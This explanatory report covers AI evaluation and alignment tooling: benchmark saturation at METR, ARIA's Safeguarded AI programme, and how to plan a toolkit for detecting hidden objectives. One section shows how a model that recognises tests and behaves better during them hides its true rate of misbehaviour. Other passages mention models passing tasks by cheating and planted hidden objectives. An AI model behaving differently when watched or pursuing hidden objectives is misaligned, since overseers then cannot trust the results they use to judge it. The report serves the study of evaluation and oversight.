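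A test cannot rank models that all score close to zero or all close to 100. It is most informative between those extremes, and the best models' scores rose by more than half of that range in six months.

METR's main measure is harder to exhaust because it has no fixed maximum. METR estimates how long its tasks take a skilled person, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, called its time horizon. In outline, it fits this curve to the model's results:

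P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. To estimate h, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails, but it has few tasks that the strongest models fail.

The version released in January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. If all 31 tasks took exactly eight hours and b were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 21 of them, and one with a 40-hour horizon about 26. About five faulty or unusually easy tasks could therefore more than double the estimated horizon.

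On 22 January, METR (2026) described its benchmark as beginning to saturate, with errors of more than a factor of two in each direction for recent models. A week later it released a new version with twice as many long tasks. On 8 May, just over three months after that release, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The Decoder reported METR's view that the suite could still show that a new model was much more capable than existing ones, though not by how much.

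METR published its next update on 20 November, more than six months after the notice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

### Upkeep means replacement

The Inspect framework has been in use since 2024, while the tests people run on it have been replaced over time. Tests become too easy for new models, so their owners have to keep writing harder ones. Inspect also needs maintenance, but it doesn't have this problem.

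Maintaining and running these tests takes a lot of work. In January, METR revised its March 2025 set of 170 tasks, removing 15, changing 53 and adding 73. Two-fifths of the original tasks had needed correction or removal in less than a year, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or models could pass by cheating. Measuring each new model takes at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to review suspicious runs. In May, METR listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a measurement.

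Replacing the tasks also makes it harder to compare new results with earlier ones. METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, in some cases because companies had withdrawn the older models. Unlike a laboratory mapping the mouse brain, which can try a better method on another mouse, METR could not retest the withdrawn models. With the new tasks, METR's estimate of the doubling time of time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and it attributed much of the difference to the change in tasks.

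AI models can take over part of this work. Anthropic presented Bloom as a faster way to produce evaluations, because ordinary ones take a long time to develop and may soon be obsolete. Bloom can generate new scenarios for a behaviour someone has already chosen, but deciding what is worth testing seems harder to automate. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

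Agents now work for so long in a test that reconstructing what happened can take an expert considerable time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transect* (2026) describes a program, released by the institute that October, that turns a long transcript into an interactive report. The institute warned that automated judgements of transcripts can be wrong, so reviewers still need to check the original passages.

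Publishing a test can make it less useful, because a company may train a model on text that includes the test, and the model may then do well because it has seen the answers. The genome laboratories did not face this problem when they released their data immediately, since more people could use the data and the genome stayed the same. METR therefore keeps some of its tasks private. Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the US government's AI standards centre, also withheld its questions. A Scale executive told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that models overfit to widely distributed tests. Scale benefits from this argument because it sells testing services, but the problem is real. Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

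The shared collections need people to maintain them. Inspect Evals, which the nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains, accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. Other users can report a fault and upload their logs, but the maintainers have to investigate the fault.

### When a model recognises the test

A test of behaviour can fail while its results seem to improve, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Researchers then learn little about how it behaves the rest of the time. It is usually easier to see when a capability test has stopped being useful, because scores approach the maximum.

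Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Let r be the share of tests it recognises and m the share of the others in which it misbehaves. Researchers will then observe:

observed rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × m

If m is 10 per cent and the model recognises half the tests, the observed rate is 5 per cent. If a later model recognises 90 per cent of them, the observed rate falls to 1 per cent. Its developers would appear to have removed four-fifths of the problem, although m had not changed.

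Real models are less consistent than this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean results on Anthropic's tests had much the same cause. When Anthropic released Petri 3.0 in 2026, it acknowledged that models can often tell from artificial details that they are being tested, despite researchers' efforts to make the situations realistic. Petri's second version had already included changes meant to reduce this. The problem requires continuing work because a more capable model may notice details that an earlier one missed.

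Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which tests a model with the same background instructions and surrounding software that it has in real use. This should remove some of the test's artificial details. Anthropic can easily do this for Claude because it wrote both the instructions and the software. An outside auditor who wants an equally realistic test of a closed model has to get them from the company it is auditing.

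## Planning an alignment tooling project

Tests of a model's behaviour cover only the situations that testers think to try. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme, began in 2024 to seek mathematical guarantees instead. Its managers have since cancelled one part, redirected another and put more money into building tools. They published their reasons, so a sponsor planning a similar project can learn from these decisions as well as from the result.

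### How Safeguarded AI changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, runs the programme. David Dalrymple, its first director, wrote the original plan. In place of a clean test result, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wanted a guarantee of this kind:

for every starting condition C in a family I: P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p

The family may be infinite, so nobody could establish the guarantee by testing one condition at a time. Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" workflow, which for an electricity grid would go roughly as follows:

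1. Engineers, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, and people audit it.
2. They specify which outcomes are unsafe and how much risk is acceptable. One of Dalrymple's examples sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.
3. They train an AI system to control the grid, and another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
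4. A program simple enough for people to verify checks the proof. The controller goes into service only if the proof passes.

Dalrymple divided the work into software tools, machine-learning research and applications. He wanted the project to deliver, by its end, at least one demonstration of an AI system that outperformed existing operations and carried a safety guarantee. He hoped this would convince scientists that guarantees were practical and so serve the project's mission, which was to get the main players in AI to agree to use the most powerful systems only with such guarantees.

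ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. It had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, according to its page of funding calls, *Safeguarded AI*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and thought ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to the toolkit, more than the £14.2 million it had offered software teams earlier in the year (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). ARIA also widened the toolkit's purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

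In 2026 ARIA dropped its planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nine teams had won first-round funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish and considered extensions for only a few. It had wanted these projects to show a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

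Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and restated the programme's aims in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

This recasting is unusual because ARIA kept a toolkit that had been in the plan since 2024 and gave it a different mission, rather than replacing a mission with a tool. ARIA also published what it had dropped and why, which the BRAIN Initiative's planners had not provided for.

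The new mission is further from alignment than the old one. Verified software may keep out an attacker who uses AI, but it does not make an AI system do what its developers intend. Some of the new projects, such as work on containing AI agents, are closer to the original concern. Ammann listed as an open question for the programme whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they do not, AI will be less useful for building the toolkit, so the programme now depends partly on other people's alignment research.

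### Three plans, with invented figures

Suppose a sponsor wants to detect hidden objectives in deployed models, like the one Anthropic planted for its 2025 auditing game. The sponsor can afford one of three plans. Under Plan A, it spends the whole budget on a toolkit for other researchers. Under Plan B, it spends two-thirds on the toolkit and reserves the rest for teams that must use it to answer a specific question, such as whether a chatbot steers customers towards its developer's products while denying it. Under Plan C, it pays researchers to look for hidden objectives directly.

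All the figures below are invented. The overall chance is the product of the four links.

| Plan | Delivered | Used | Findings | Mission advanced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: toolkit only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.032 |
| B: toolkit and user teams | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.128 |
| C: direct research | – | – | – | – | 0.06 |

Plan B's builders have less money, so they are slightly less likely to finish. Even so, Plan B is about four times as likely as Plan A to advance the mission, and about twice as likely as Plan C. Better engineering would help Plan A little, because even certain delivery would raise its chance of advancing the mission only from 0.032 to 0.036.

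Plan B's advantage depends heavily on uptake. If u is the probability that researchers use its toolkit, its overall chance is:

0.8 × u × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16u

This equals Plan C's 0.06 when u, the probability of uptake, is 0.375. If u is lower, the sponsor should choose direct research. Plan A would need a u of about 0.74 to match Plan C.

Besides paying people to use the toolkit, the sponsor has to choose a question that the toolkit can help answer and whose answer matters. If the reserved money raised uptake to 0.8 but left the last two probabilities at Plan A's 0.3, Plan B would come to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.058, slightly less than Plan C.

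Small errors also compound. If each of Plan B's four probabilities is a fifth lower, the overall chance falls to 0.052, and direct research is again the better option. The estimate for Plan C could be just as far off, but a planner is less likely to notice because nobody has broken that estimate into steps.

The calculation leaves out what the formula usually does, including unplanned uses, delay and harm. The harm could be serious, because a developer might release a dangerous model after a public detector found nothing. The calculation also treats an advance as equally valuable under every plan, which especially undervalues Plan A, since a good toolkit could help dozens of teams. But the researchers in Plan C would probably also write some software that other people might adopt.

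### A first user and a simple baseline

NIGMS, the US institute that funded the Protein Structure Initiative, now requires its tool builders to work with users. Its *RM1 Biomedical Technology Optimization and Dissemination (BTOD) FAQs* ask each centre to improve its technology on "driving" projects, biomedical studies that serve as test beds. These projects need their own funding, should come from institutions around the country, and should change during the grant. A biologist with separate funding and a question to answer can complain about a bad tool or stop using it. Changing the projects also makes it harder for builders to design everything around one friendly laboratory.

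Plan B's user teams are a weaker test of the toolkit, because its sponsor pays them and they would probably use it even if it were poor. The sponsor could improve the plan by adding a user who already has a decision to make, such as an auditor who must report on a model before its release.

ARIA's experience shows that early users are valuable, but also that a project's users can change. After outside feedback, Dalrymple brought forward the first call for applications so that future users could influence the tools. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA then turned to cybersecurity, so the toolkit's builders had a different set of users. In its new call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA refused to fund pure tooling projects in this part of the programme. It required every team to produce a working security component and called adoption the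 programme's "ultimate test of success".

The planner also needs a simple alternative for comparison. In 2024 Dalrymple preferred applications where people already had a way to handle the problem, even a costly or approximate one, so that researchers could measure the improvement. For hidden objectives, the obvious alternative is to talk to the model. The sponsor could plant objectives in several models, give some auditors the toolkit and others only a chat window, and allow both groups the same time and computing budget. Many of the tools in AuditBench would have failed this test. The sponsor should agree in advance on how much better the toolkit must perform, then test a prototype while there is still money to redirect.

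Someone other than the builders should do the testing. ARIA planned to have a "red team" attack the software of all its cybersecurity teams, and ruled out appointing the same organisation to both build and attack.

### Moving from building to use

The BRAIN Initiative had dates for shifting from building tools to making discoveries, but tool building remained its main work. Such a shift is more likely to happen on time if funding shifts on the same date. In Plan B, the sponsor could start paying the user teams in a fixed month, even if the toolkit was unfinished, so that the builders could not use up the reserved third by running late.

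ARIA's cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and the teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. The agency has funded eight projects for £22 million. The first were due to start in September 2026, so it is too early to say whether the schedule works. The schedule is also better suited to components that a team can finish in six weeks than to a large platform.

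NIGMS funds each stage through separate grants. It replaced its long-standing programme of technology centres with one focused on later-stage tools. The Department of Health and Human Services, its parent department, defines these as tools that specialists can readily use but that need more work before most researchers can. *Request for Information* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate scheme that gives researchers access to mature technologies, which need no further development. This arrangement gives builders a clear test for when a tool is ready to leave each stage, though some tools may still qualify for neither grant.

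ARIA also gives teams 12 months after a project ends to take steps towards using or selling their verified software. If a team takes none, the agency may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. This would stop an inactive owner from withholding the software from people who want it, though it would not create demand.

### Paying for upkeep

Another funder may not take over a successful tool. Britain's Research Software Maintenance Fund exists to do this, but it supports few of its applicants. In the first round, 143 teams submitted full applications. Reviewers' initial scores put all of them in the fundable range, but the budget of about £3 million covered only 13 (Chue Hong, Aragon and Roubickova, 2025, *Research Software Maintenance Fund*). The second round drew 229 initial applications and made 19 awards, or about one in 12 (Aragon and Chue Hong,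 2026, *Research Software Maintenance Fund awards funding to 19 projects in Round 2*). Each award is worth at most £150,000 and lasts no more than a year.

These were mostly tools for sciences such as climate modelling and medical imaging, but alignment tools face the same difficulty. According to the Institute for Research Software's *Research Software Maintenance Fund*, even widely used software can struggle to find money for maintenance because so much research funding rewards novelty. ARIA has not settled who will maintain and govern the toolkit after the programme ends in 2027, which Ammann lists among the open questions.

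The burden varies with a tool's size. Superbloom's *Funding and Sustainability* summarises interviews in which developers of very specialised tools, with one author and one purpose, had less trouble than developers of slightly larger projects. Some foundational tools had become almost too important for anyone to let them fail. A toolkit for hidden objectives would probably fall in between. It might have enough users to produce a steady flow of requests, but too few for a large company to rescue it.

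Upkeep should include finding out who uses the tool. *Best practices to evaluate the impact of biomedical research software* reports a survey of developers in a US cancer-software programme, who valued this information but lacked the time and money to collect it. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research*, 27 per cent of the developers did not know what methods to use. The researchers also found that papers mentioned a program more often if it had fuller documentation and clear contact details. They could not tell whether the documentation attracted users or whether careful teams wrote both better software and better manuals. Documentation costs little enough to be worth funding in either case.

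### Deciding when to stop

Dalrymple had decided that ARIA would probably reject all the machine-learning proposals, but it had not occurred to him that the agency could cancel the selection so close to the deadline. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. If ARIA had written down in advance what would make the work unnecessary, Dalrymple might have seen the option sooner.

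Stopping was also fairly easy because ARIA had not yet awarded the £18 million. It had offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare proposals. A sponsor who waits until an organisation has hired staff and built half a platform will meet the resistance that Merton described.

The sponsor can use the worked example's threshold of 0.375 to decide whether to start Plan B, but it is too high for deciding whether to stop. Suppose the builders have finished the toolkit and a third of the money remains. Giving that money to the user teams offers a chance of u × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2u. If a third of the budget would buy a third of Plan C's chance, direct research offers 0.02. The sponsor should therefore continue unless u is below 0.1. This threshold is lower because the building costs are already spent.

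Stopping at that point saves little, so the rule should apply while the toolkit is still a prototype. For example, the sponsor might name five teams and agree to move the unspent money to direct research if the prototype fails to beat the chat window, or if fewer than two of the teams have used it in their own work after nine months. Someone who does not work on the toolkit should make the decision.

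### When AI writes the code

Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. If other developers can work this way, a sponsor will get a toolkit sooner and with fewer programmers. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken people an estimated two to 17 weeks. Computing costs offset part of the saving on staff. ARIA expects a typical cybersecurity team to have only two to four people but to budget up to £200,000 for computing in an average eight-week cycle.

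Cheaper building does little for Plan A, which was already likely to deliver. It helps Plan B more, since the sponsor can spend the savings on the teams investigating the question. It may also help Plan C, because researchers can produce the software they need as they go. If that raised Plan C's chance from 0.06 to 0.09, Plan B would need an uptake of 0.56 instead of 0.375 to match it. Uptake might also fall, because a researcher who can get a custom tool quickly has less reason to learn a shared one. Shared software would still help teams exchange tests.

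Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning work because he expected companies to develop the same abilities anyway. The same reasoning might apply to parts of the toolkit if AI agents can write verification software as quickly as other software. ARIA's best answer is probably that companies have less reason to build an open system that their competitors can use and inspect. Planners should now ask whether a tool will still be worth having if AI companies release something similar first.

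The work of checking the result is harder to reduce. ARIA chose a field where machines can do much of the checking, because a small program can check a proof no matter how an AI found it. Proofs used to take a huge amount of work to produce. Verifying seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA cites a recent benchmark in which language models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in one programming language, but only 27 per cent in another.

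People still have to decide what a proof should establish. A proof shows only that software meets its specification, and the specification may overlook a real attack. ARIA also warns that AI systems searching relentlessly for proofs will find flaws in the proof checker itself, so it invited teams to verify the checker too.

Checking is even harder for hidden objectives. Researchers have no agreed formal specification of a model without a hidden objective, so they cannot use a proof checker. They can plant objectives in models and see which detectors find them, but as code becomes easier to produce, more useless detectors will pass this test by luck. If an AI system writes 200 useless detectors and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about ten will pass. If the sponsor then tests those ten on new models with different planted objectives, and luck on the first test does not help on the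 second, the expected number that pass falls to 0.5. The sponsor therefore needs to hold some models back for later tests, and to pay for more of them as detectors become easier to produce.

Choosing the question may also remain slow, as METR's disappointment with AI-designed evaluations suggests. Future models may do better, but for now a sponsor who saves money on programming has good reason to spend it on people who can choose a worthwhile question and on the models needed to test the answer.
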